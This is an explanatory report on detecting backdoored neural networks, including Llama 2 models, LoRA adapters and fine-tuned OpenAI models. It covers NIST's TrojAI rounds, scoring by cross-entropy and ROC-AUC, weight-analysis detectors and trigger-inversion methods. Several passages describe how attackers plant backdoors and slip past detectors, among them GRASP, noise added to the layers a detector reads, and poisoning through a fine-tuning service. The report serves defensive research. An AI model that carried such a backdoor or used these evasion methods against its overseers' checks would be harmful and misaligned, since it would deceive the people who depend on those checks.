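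Reese and colleagues also found that methods that search for the trigger did better on models trained from scratch. They attribute this to the lack of a single reference model to compare with, but that is a reason for weight analysis to do worse.

Every model in the April 2024 round was a version of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable language model, with 7 billion weights. Half had been fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a separate file. For those models, the detector could read the changes directly instead of subtracting the base model's weights to find them. NIST also referred teams to Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, for clean examples.

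This is very different from the 2019 plan, in which detectors could not count on having a trusted copy for comparison. It does match a real danger that Reese and colleagues describe, in which someone downloads a well-known model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A buyer who knows which model it came from can make the same comparison. But subtraction hides a backdoor that was already in the original.

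### Which models were good enough

Besides the 19,264 models in the datasets, Reese and colleagues count 28,235 "leftover" models that the evaluators made but did not use. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras and others failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success rate.

Accuracy mattered because a badly trained model can look backdoored. If it always mistakes one type of sign for another, a detector may report the consistent error as an attack. In the first two image rounds, the models had to classify more than 99% of clean images correctly. Even so, false alarms from ordinary errors were a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

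The ASR requirement ensured that a model labelled "backdoored" had a working backdoor. NIST's descriptions of the first two rounds give no minimum, so it's hard to know how weak the weakest backdoors in those rounds were. The requirement also means that the main tests provide little evidence about backdoors that work only occasionally, which might be enough for an attacker.

The filter missed some errors. Because of a software bug, four training models and two test models in the first round were labeled "poisoned" but had no trigger. A detector that correctly gave both test models a 1% chance of having a backdoor would be penalized 4.61 for each, which would add 0.09 to its average over the 100 test models. That is over a quarter of the total error allowed by the target.

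### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

Suppose two detectors examine a clean model. One puts the probability of a backdoor at 0.99 and the other at 0.6. Both are wrong if the cut-off is 0.5, but the first has a cross-entropy of −log(0.01), or 4.61, which is about five times the second's −log(0.4), or 0.92.

Now suppose both detectors examine five clean and five backdoored models, and both wrongly flag the same clean model and miss the same backdoored one. The confident detector always answers 0.99 or 0.01. It is right about eight models out of ten, but its average is 0.93, worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. The hesitant detector always answers 0.6 or 0.4, and gets 0.59. If the confident detector changed its answers to 0.8 and 0.2, it would get 0.50, even though the new answers would be based on no new information about the models.

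Early detectors were often right but badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities did not match how often they were right. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent much time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. This improved their scores but did not help them distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. The name is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. Both detectors in the example put the ten models in the same order, so they get the same ROC-AUC, 0.8.

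The two measures can rank detectors differently. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on a detector of that name, reproduces results from a practice round in June 2020. One entry from a team called UCF-XR had a ROC-AUC of 0.958 and a cross-entropy of 0.315. One from IceTorch had a worse ROC-AUC, 0.932, but a better cross-entropy, 0.289.

ROC-AUC was probably the right choice for comparing research methods, but it is less helpful to somebody with one model to check. A detector that gives every backdoored model a score of 0.02 and every clean model 0.01 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a buyer who doesn't know the right cut-off would think all of them were safe.

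ROC-AUC also does not depend on how common backdoors are. For example, if a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct when half the models tested are backdoored. When only one model in 1,000 is backdoored, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, although the ROC-AUC is the same.

### How far a score can be trusted

Within a round, the comparison between detectors was about as fair as possible, because they all examined the same hidden models on the same equipment. The test models came from what NIST calls an "identical generating distribution" to the training models, so teams had practised on the same kinds of trigger, architecture and data. NIST's *Results* warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

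Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the evaluators kept changing the difficulty, so a lower score in a later year may just reflect a harder test. NIST's *License* allows its staff to use submitted containers to help design later rounds. When the evaluators prepared a round on Android malware, they first tried existing detection methods on their models. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one of the attacks.

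Small test sets are another problem. If half of the 12 test models in the April 2024 round had backdoors, there were only 36 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model. A detector that gave random scores would have nearly a 5% chance of a ROC-AUC above 0.8, and in 20 attempts it would more likely than not exceed 0.8 at least once. With 100 test models, as in the first image round, a random detector would practically never score that high.

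The evaluators could also test only attacks they had thought of and built. They left out backdoors in a model's architecture, reasoning that a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs and ask about any differences. Their text triggers were all specific words or phrases inserted into the input, and none changed the whole text as the colour filters changed a whole picture. A model that misbehaves whenever somebody writes to it in a formal style, for instance, has no trigger phrase to find, so a detector's score in the text rounds is very weak evidence of whether it would catch such a model.

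## Tests of detectors that read a model's weights

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's stored numbers without running the model. It needs no example inputs, and much the same program can examine an image classifier or a malware filter. For most TrojAI versions, researchers collect models they know to be clean or backdoored and train a program to find numerical differences between the two groups. Nobody has to specify in advance what a backdoor looks like in the weights, but the detector only learns about the kinds of backdoor in the collection.

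### From a file of weights to a probability

Each layer's weights form a matrix, a grid with a row for every unit and a column for every input to it. According to Reese and colleagues, a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) wrote a program that computes statistics for each matrix, including the smallest and largest weights, the average, the spread, and various measures of size and shape. Together, the statistics for all the layers form one long list of numbers describing the model. A standard learning program, such as a random forest (which combines the predictions of many small decision trees), is trained on the lists for the labelled models and then estimates the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

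In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as they might if they have to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the overall size of the weights in each matrix with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On models from an image round of September 2022, the clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that the average norm distinguished them no better than chance. A random forest given each layer's norm separately classified 64% of the models correctly, though the team had no strong explanation for why the norms were informative.

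Other statistics describe the shape of a matrix. When a layer multiplies its inputs by the matrix, it stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are called singular values, with σ₁ the largest, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. The stable rank measures how evenly the layer stretches its inputs:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

If a tiny layer has two singular values and both are 2, its stable rank is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. If tampering raises one of them to 4, the stable rank falls to (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25, because one direction now dominates. A backdoor that adds a single strong rule, such as "yellow square means speed limit", could plausibly leave this sort of mark. So could plenty of legitimate training, which is why ICSI's program combines many statistics and learns from labelled models which values are unusual. (Reese and colleagues print a denominator that would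 make the stable rank of every matrix exactly 1. This must be a slip, and the formula above is the standard one.)

### The same model in a different order

Comparing individual weights across models should reveal more than summary statistics do, but matching units can be in different places in models trained from random weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's outputs, because the next layer only adds up what it receives. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, a number with 158 digits, and an attacker could also shuffle the units on purpose.

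ICSI's statistics avoid the problem because norms and singular values don't depend on the order. Huster and colleagues kept the individual weights but sorted them from smallest to largest within each block. The lists (5, 1, −2) and (−2, 5, 1) both become (−2, 1, 5), so a detector can compare the tenth-largest weight in one model with the tenth-largest in another. Sorting preserves every value but discards the information about which units each weight connects.

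SRI International built a neural network that reads other networks' weights and cannot be affected by their order. To derive the design, SRI asked what form a formula must take if shuffling its n inputs never changes the result. Up to squares and products of pairs, the only possibility is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

This formula has four coefficients to learn, however many inputs there are. Without the restriction, a formula of the same kind for 100 inputs has 10,101, by SRI's count. With fewer coefficients, the detector should need fewer labelled models. Real weight matrices are more complicated because both rows and columns can change order. SRI's network handles them by stacking many operations of this kind.

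SRI's network needed so much memory to read raw weights that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, so SRI mostly gave it histograms of the weights instead. On models that screen PDFs for malware, the network had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 with histograms and 0.80 with raw weights, while ICSI's much simpler statistics scored 0.99. SRI's network also treated the layers as interchangeable, and Reese and colleagues suggest that this assumption may have been too strong.

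### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues asked whether a detector could be as simple as a weighted sum. Theirs computes

score = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The w's are 1,000 weights from the model under inspection, and the v's and b are numbers the detector has learned from labelled models. To choose the 1,000, the team first narrows the search to the 25 most informative blocks of weights, because a block with 20 million weights could otherwise crowd out a more useful one with 64. It then tests each weight in those blocks individually and keeps those whose values best separate clean models from backdoored ones.

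If all the models started from the same original model, the detector also subtracts the original's weights. Subtraction alone should make no difference to a weighted sum, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount, which the constant b can offset. It helps mainly when combined with normalisation, which divides each block of weights by its standard deviation. Normalisation then puts the changes made in fine-tuning on a common scale, instead of mostly rescaling the original weights that every model shares.

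Subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. It had no effect in two reinforcement-learning rounds, which is expected because those models started from random weights and had no common original.

Whether sorting helped or hurt depended on the models' starting weights. On a small image network trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. A weight's position is arbitrary in such a model, so sorting removes noise. On a fine-tuned ResNet, a common type of image model, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Fine-tuning probably leaves the function of most units roughly unchanged, so a weight in a given position has a similar role in every model, and sorting removes that information.

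Sorting may lower scores less than the ResNet result suggests. The sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the hidden test models of the same image round, but sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81 in the question-answering round.

### Scores by round

The table gives ROC-AUC for the three approaches. "Best other" is the best competing method that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard. That method may also have used weights. A dash means no score is available.

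| Round | Task | ICSI statistics | Linear | SRI network | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11 | image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 12 | malware | 0.99 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 13 | object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | – | 0.93 |
| 14 | reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15 | question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – | 0.99 |
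| 16 | reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | 1.00 |
| 17 | malware | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 18 | malware | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Many of these scores are excellent, and the detectors were often fast. ICSI's program got through all the models in round 12 in about ten minutes. (Round 13 took it 34 hours, because it computed singular values for a great many matrices.)

In Round 13, the hidden test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The linear method did barely better than guessing, and the only method to score above 0.8 searched for the trigger. Round 13 is probably a better guide for a buyer than the rounds with scores near 1.0, in which the detectors were trained on models very like the ones in the test.

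Huster and colleagues, however, found some evidence that weight analysis can detect backdoors with a new type of trigger, at least when the same people make all the models from the same data. They trained 400 small models to classify pictures of clothing, using two types of trigger for the backdoored ones. With sorting, a detector trained on one type scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on models with the other.

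In round 18, ICSI's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97. Answering 50% every time would have given a better cross-entropy, 0.69, so the detector's probabilities were unreliable.

### Why larger models are harder

ICSI found that its detector did worse on larger models when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. To see why, suppose a trigger has to raise a unit's total by 10. If ten of the unit's inputs each have a value of 1 when the trigger is present, their weights must rise by 1 each. With 1,000 such inputs, a rise of 0.01 in each weight is enough, and ordinary training could easily hide changes that small. A large model with an easy task also has many weights it barely needs, which an attacker can alter without harming its normal accuracy. But the trend isn't certain, because models of different sizes often have different architectures, and Reese and colleagues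 think backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures.

Larger models also give a detector more chances to find a coincidental pattern. If 11 clean and 12 backdoored models each had 100 million weights, all unrelated to the backdoor, about 150 of those weights would still separate the two groups perfectly by chance. With 25 models in each group, almost certainly none would.

The ninth round covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, and Huster and colleagues needed a separate detector for each. They had only about 23 labelled models per detector, and many of the detectors did poorly. After NIST released the test models, the team added them to the training set, making it about four times as large. The average ROC-AUC on the holdout models was then still only 0.77. The team found that its method generally needed about 50 labelled models to work well.

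### What a buyer would need

A buyer would therefore need roughly 50 models, some clean and some backdoored, with the same architecture as the model being inspected and a similar task. Vendors are unlikely to provide them. The buyer could make them, but would have to guess how the attacker works, and making that many large language models would be expensive.

A detector that reads a model's weights gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify a trigger that the buyer could test or show to the vendor, so it is hard to prove that a suspicious model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then searching for a trigger in the models it flags.

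A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a test that can work on a single model. A classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the model give the same answer for every input, that answer's row has to respond to a much wider range of signals than the others, and it tends to accumulate large positive weights. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12, the result is 7/9, or 0.78, which is suspiciously high for five numbers.

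The test is for triggers that work on every class and should be weaker against one that affects only stop signs. The normal variation between rows also depends on the architecture and data, so the buyer would still set a better cut-off with labelled models.

### Adapters for language models

Since 2024, much of the research on weight analysis has shifted to adapters, the separate files in which LoRA stores the changes made in fine-tuning. LoRA compresses these changes by storing two narrow matrices in place of a full matrix of changes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank is the maximum number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix.

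Adapters take little compute to train, so researchers can build large labelled collections of them, which is impractical for whole models. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. The network was at least 98% accurate for each of seven base models, the largest with 13 billion weights.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses just 20 statistics from one layer's attention matrices, which help the model relate words to each other. For each of three base models, the researchers trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 of each, and it classified them all correctly. But the test used the same two triggers as the training set, and the researchers assumed the attacker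 was not trying to evade the detector.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether a single statistic, the variation in Frobenius norm between an adapter's matrices, could identify poisoned adapters. Its ROC-AUC was 1.0 on adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but only 0.64 on adapters for a model from the same family with 7 billion weights, because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Both experiments had only four clean adapters, so neither gives a good estimate of how much clean adapters vary.

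A cut-off can also fail on the same base model if the adapter's rank is different. Lelle's cut-off for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. This is easier to fix, since the adapter's settings file lists its rank and a buyer can use a different cut-off for each rank.

The two studies from 2026 also reached different conclusions about which statistics reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoors concentrated the changes in a few directions, while the norm alone was a weak clue. Lelle found that norms worked very well on the smaller model and that concentration was close to useless. They looked at different parts of the model, which may explain some of the difference. Lelle's backdoor was mainly outside the attention matrices, and replacing the output of one set of matrices there with a clean adapter's output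 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Still, a buyer can't assume that a statistic from one paper will work on another model.

It is also unclear whether these detectors work on new attacks. Sun and colleagues report that theirs did, without retraining. But *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on unfamiliar attacks and datasets and found that a high score on familiar ones did not necessarily mean a high score on unfamiliar ones. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains language models to read the weights of tiny networks with about 2,000 weights each. One version scored 0.974 on one type of backdoor and 0.496 on a stealthier type, so the type of attack can matter a lot even in a very small model.

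### Doing without labelled models

Two other methods don't need labelled collections. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned language model and find the directions in which the weights changed most. They then run the fine-tuned model and raise an alarm when its internal activity lines up with one of these directions more or less strongly than it has before. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method detected 93% to 100% of trigger uses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

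This method could be very useful to a buyer who knows the base model, but it monitors a model in use, so it cannot clear a model before deployment. The first alarm may come only when the attacker uses the backdoor. Without the base model, Zhong and Raghunathan got perfect detection on some models and nearly random results on others.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method for reading part of the trigger phrase from a model's weights without running the model. Even when the attacker had not changed the layers the method reads, it identified a word or word fragment from the trigger in 12 of 14 models.

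But when an attacker left more layers untouched and then made other changes to the layers the detector reads, the detector found the trigger in 0 of 16 models. In eight of those models the other changes were random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger remained detectable in individual places in the weights, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it. An attacker who knows which layers the current detector reads can hide the trigger from it without weakening the attack.

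## Tests of detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. The detector runs the model on a few clean inputs and keeps altering them until it finds a change that reliably produces a wrong answer. If the search works, it gives the buyer a candidate trigger, which weight analysis can't provide. But altered inputs can fool clean models too, so the detector must also distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness.

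### Neural Cleanse

Much of this work builds on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers by Bolun Wang and colleagues. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model put pictures from every other class into that one. Making a clean model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign should take a large change, but a small square is enough if the model has the yellow-square backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the trigger as a "shortcut" from the true class to the one the attacker chose.

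The search adjusts a pattern and a mask. The mask has a value m for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers it:

altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × pattern pixel

Where m is 0 the picture stays the same, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, Neural Cleanse tries to minimise

(the model's error when the wanted answer is t) + λ × (the sum of m over all pixels)

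The first part falls as the model assigns more of the altered pictures to class t. The second keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between them. The search uses the same method as training, but changes the mask and pattern instead of the weights.

The result is one mask size for each class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index, which *BELT* (2023) gives as

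index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, according to *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024).

Suppose a model sorts signs into five types, and the mask sizes are 12, 50, 54, 60 and 62. The median is 54, the distances from it are 42, 4, 0, 6 and 8, and the median of those distances is 6. The index is 42 / (1.4826 × 6), or 4.7, so Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor that targets the class with the smallest mask. If the size of that mask were 45 instead of 12, the index would be 1.0 and the model would pass.

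A cut-off of 2 is questionable for models with many classes, because the smallest of many ordinary values is often far from the median. If the mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, the chance of at least one mask being more than two standard deviations below the median would be about 20% for a model with 10 classes and about 90% for one with 100.

More classes also require more searches. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation required is proportional to the number of classes, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that it takes several days for some networks.

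The search can also get stuck on a mediocre trigger that no slight adjustment improves, and so miss the real one. Or it can find a pattern that works as a trigger but that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example in which the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looks like an actual airplane and works almost perfectly.

### Better searches for image triggers

Neural Cleanse did badly on TrojAI's image models, whose triggers varied in shape, colour and position. In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) report ROC-AUCs between 0.50 and 0.63 for Neural Cleanse on the first four rounds. Their method, TopoTrigger, keeps the mask and pattern but changes the search criteria.

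One change is a preference for triggers in one piece. Searches like Neural Cleanse's often produce specks scattered over the picture, which an attacker could hardly put on a sticky note. To measure the scatter, TopoTrigger treats the mask as a landscape in which m is the height of each pixel. Imagine the landscape under water. As the water level falls, each peak emerges as an island, and two islands merge when the land between them emerges. The penalty is the sum of

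(height at which the island emerges − height at which it merges)²

over all islands except the most prominent one. If there are two other islands, and one emerges at 0.6 and merges at 0.2 while the other emerges at 0.5 and merges at 0.3, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.20. The search can reduce it by lowering the extra peaks or by raising the land that connects them to the main one.

TopoTrigger also saves time by searching for any change that makes the model give a wrong answer, instead of searching for each class separately. This may find an easy wrong answer instead of the attacker's, so TopoTrigger runs three searches and rewards each for finding something different from the earlier ones. A small neural network, trained on labelled models, then estimates the probability of a backdoor from the candidate triggers' size, position, shape and effectiveness.

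TopoTrigger had ROC-AUCs of 0.90, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92 on the four rounds. Hu and colleagues measured these scores by cross-validation, training the network on some of the models and testing it on others, rather than in NIST's blind test. In the fourth round, leaving out the penalty for scattered triggers lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.89, and running one search instead of three lowered it to 0.85. The margins of error were up to 0.06, so the benefit of the penalty is uncertain.

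Purdue University's K-Arm still searches each class separately but doesn't finish every search. It works on one class briefly and then chooses again, favouring classes whose triggers are small or shrinking fast. The choice is partly random because early progress can be misleading. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the attacker's class stayed larger than many of the others until the fifth round of searching. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full.

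False alarms were a bigger problem than speed. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in rounds two to four. Many of the "triggers" were ordinary features of the target class, like the airplane above. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses natural trojans. The team's filter, Ex-Ray, uses clean pictures to find which of the model's units account for the difference between two classes. If a candidate trigger works mainly through the same units, Ex-Ray filters it out as natural.

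Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and raised overall accuracy by 17% to 41%, but it also increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Liu and colleagues call this increase small, but it might matter to a buyer worried about sabotage.

Colour filters have no small mask to find, so they need a different kind of search. FeatureRE, another Purdue method, looks for the trigger in the model's internal activity as well as in the picture. It relies on the tendency of triggers to produce a consistent internal pattern, separate from the patterns of ordinary features. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) shows that the reconstructed triggers for three attacks, including a filter, produce internal activity close to that of the real triggers. Reese and colleagues give FeatureRE's detection accuracy as 93% across several standard image datasets and types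 of attack.

### Words can't change by small steps

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) explains why trigger inversion methods for images can't be applied directly to text. A search can change a pixel's color slightly and check whether this helps, but it can't make such small changes to a word because words are discrete.

A language model converts words into numbers that can be changed gradually. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has a dictionary of about 30,000 words and word fragments and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each. A detector could adjust these numbers directly, but almost all possible lists of 768 numbers correspond to no word.

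In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a search that failed to recover a TrojAI model's trigger, the word "immensity". The search found a list of numbers that changed the model's answer for all 20 test sentences, but the real word closest to those numbers was "lankan", which changed the answer for only a quarter of the sentences.

PICCOLO, their own method, inserts a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary:

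inserted numbers = p₁ × (numbers for word 1) + p₂ × (numbers for word 2) + …

The p's add up to 1, and the search adjusts them gradually, as it would adjust pixels. It raises the p's of words that help produce the wrong answer. When one p is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is a single real word and the model behaves exactly as it normally would.

The search rarely recovers the whole trigger, especially if the trigger is a phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore takes the words with the most weight and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them, rather than trying to reconstruct the full phrase. A model that bases its answer on whether "immensity" appears in a film review probably has a backdoor, even if the detector never finds the other words of the trigger.

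Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods. It ranked first in rounds six and seven but not in round five, where the hidden models' triggers overlapped substantially with those in the training set, so a classifier that had learned the old triggers could do very well. PICCOLO needs only the model under inspection and up to 20 clean sentences for each class, without any labelled models.

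PICCOLO also scored around 0.9 on two attacks with no fixed trigger phrase. One rewrites sentences to have a certain structure, such as an opening clause with "when you" or "if it". The other replaces words with particular synonyms. Both probably leave some recurring words for PICCOLO to find, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it would detect a trigger such as a formal tone.

Purdue's later method, DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), deals with mixtures that never settle on a word. It computes the weights from scores, s, with a "temperature", T:

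pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …)

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one word, but a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a real word that doesn't work very well as a trigger. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. On 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, it was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than the four methods Reese and colleagues compare it with.

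### Models that find objects or answer questions

Searching for a trigger is much harder in object detection, because a picture contains many boxes and the trigger may affect any of them. In round ten, detectors had ten minutes per model, but older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few minutes. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. After a few search steps, it keeps only the boxes where the model's confidence in the wrong answer is rising. It also searches only for polygon triggers, which suits attacks with physical stickers but would miss a filter over the whole scene.

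On 594 models from rounds ten and thirteen, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94, against 0.61 for adapted image scanners. A patch's success rate was not always enough to identify a trigger, because some patches work more than half the time in clean models, and some of ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers worked only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also considers the model's confidence in each bounding box.

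SRI International's TIJO tests models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker can split the trigger between a patch in the picture and a word in the question, so that neither works alone. TIJO searches for both halves at once and raised the ROC-AUC on a collection of such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

Large language models have too many possible triggers to search through. A 30,000-word dictionary gives about 2.4 × 10²² five-word sequences, and a trigger can be much longer. BAIT, also from Purdue, searches for the attacker's intended output instead.

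A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, each based on all the text before it. An attacker who trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Michael! He is the best!" also trains it to follow "Michael!" with "He", and "He" with "is". Some of this habit persists without the trigger. BAIT adds the same possible first token after each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. In a clean model, "Michael" after 20 unrelated questions should lead to 20 different continuations, none of them very likely. If the same continuation is very likely after all of them, it is probably the attacker's sentence. BAIT repeats this test for each token in the vocabulary, so the search has tens of thousands of starting points instead of 10²².

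Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 language models, against 0.61 for five adapted search methods. Three were OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. BAIT may therefore help some customers of closed models, if the vendor shows them the model's probability for each token.

BAIT depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed sentence. A model that writes insecure code in response to a trigger produces different text each time, so there is no single sentence to find. The same is true of the TrojAI models that added newly invented advertisements to their answers.

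SRI's method for language models looks for sequences the model seems to have memorised, on the assumption that the trigger and response are among them. It compares how likely the second part of a sequence is after the first part with how likely it is in general. If a phrase's probability is normally 0.0001 but rises to 0.9 after certain words, those words make it 9,000 times as likely. An attacker's phrase would stand out, but so would the second half of a famous quotation.

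### Results in the TrojAI rounds

The table gives ROC-AUC by team, from Reese and colleagues. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Task | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2 | image classification | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | image classification | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4 | image classification | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 5 | sentiment | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
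| 6 | sentiment | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| 7 | names in text | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| 8 | question answering | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| 9 | several language tasks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11 | image classification | – | 0.86 | – |
| 13 | object detection | 0.93 | – | – |
| 19 | large language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Purdue's scores were steady even though the tasks changed considerably. Its cross-entropy was below 0.347, the original target for balanced test sets, in all 12 of its rounds. Indiana University's detectors were less well calibrated. In round two, their cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what they would have got by answering 50% every time.

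Reese and colleagues also list four rounds on games and cybersecurity as results for trigger inversion, with scores from 0.71 to 1.00. The table omits these rounds because the method they describe for the game rounds uses a trained classifier and measurements of how the model's decisions respond to small changes in its input, without searching for a trigger. Their claim that trigger inversion worked in more than half of the rounds is therefore somewhat overstated.

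Trigger reconstruction has been called "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme, especially as models grew. Round 13 is good evidence for this, since ODSCAN scored 0.93 on the unfamiliar models that weight analysis handled poorly. Round 11 is evidence against it, since linear weight classification scored 0.99 and SRI's search scored 0.86.

Trigger inversion should work better in large models than methods that inspect the weights. The traces in the weights get fainter as models get larger, but the trigger still has to change the output, so a detector that examines the output keeps that signal. However, each step of the search takes longer.

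The perfect scores in the language-model round are weaker evidence because the round had only 12 test models. All its backdoors also had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, which suits both BAIT and SRI's method. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. If they are right, the round must have been much easier than the real problem.

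An attacker can also make the search harder. In most backdoored models, a slightly wrong trigger still works fairly well, so the search can approach the real one through gradual improvements. TrojAI researchers developed a technique called GRASP that removes this guidance, and it defeated such searches without weakening the backdoor. The 2019 announcement had barred performers from researching new attacks, but this one was useful because it showed what their detectors relied on.

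### With few reference models, or none

Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO and BAIT can examine a single model without a collection of labelled models. TopoTrigger needs labelled models to train its final classifier, but the collection can be small. Its ROC-AUC was 0.77 with 25 labelled models from round four, 0.84 with 100 and 0.92 with 800. Reese and colleagues say that most teams adapted their detectors to work with fewer backdoored examples or none.

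Another approach, reported as one of the most successful with little data, uses distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The detector trains several students to imitate the suspicious model and applies a statistical test to their L1 norms (sums of absolute values). If the teacher has a backdoor, the students differ from it in a way the test can detect.

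The likely reason is that the student models are trained on inputs without the trigger. Their training data includes the teacher's outputs for ordinary stop signs but not for signs with a yellow square, so they have little opportunity to learn the backdoor. The buyer in effect uses the suspicious model to train a clean reference model.

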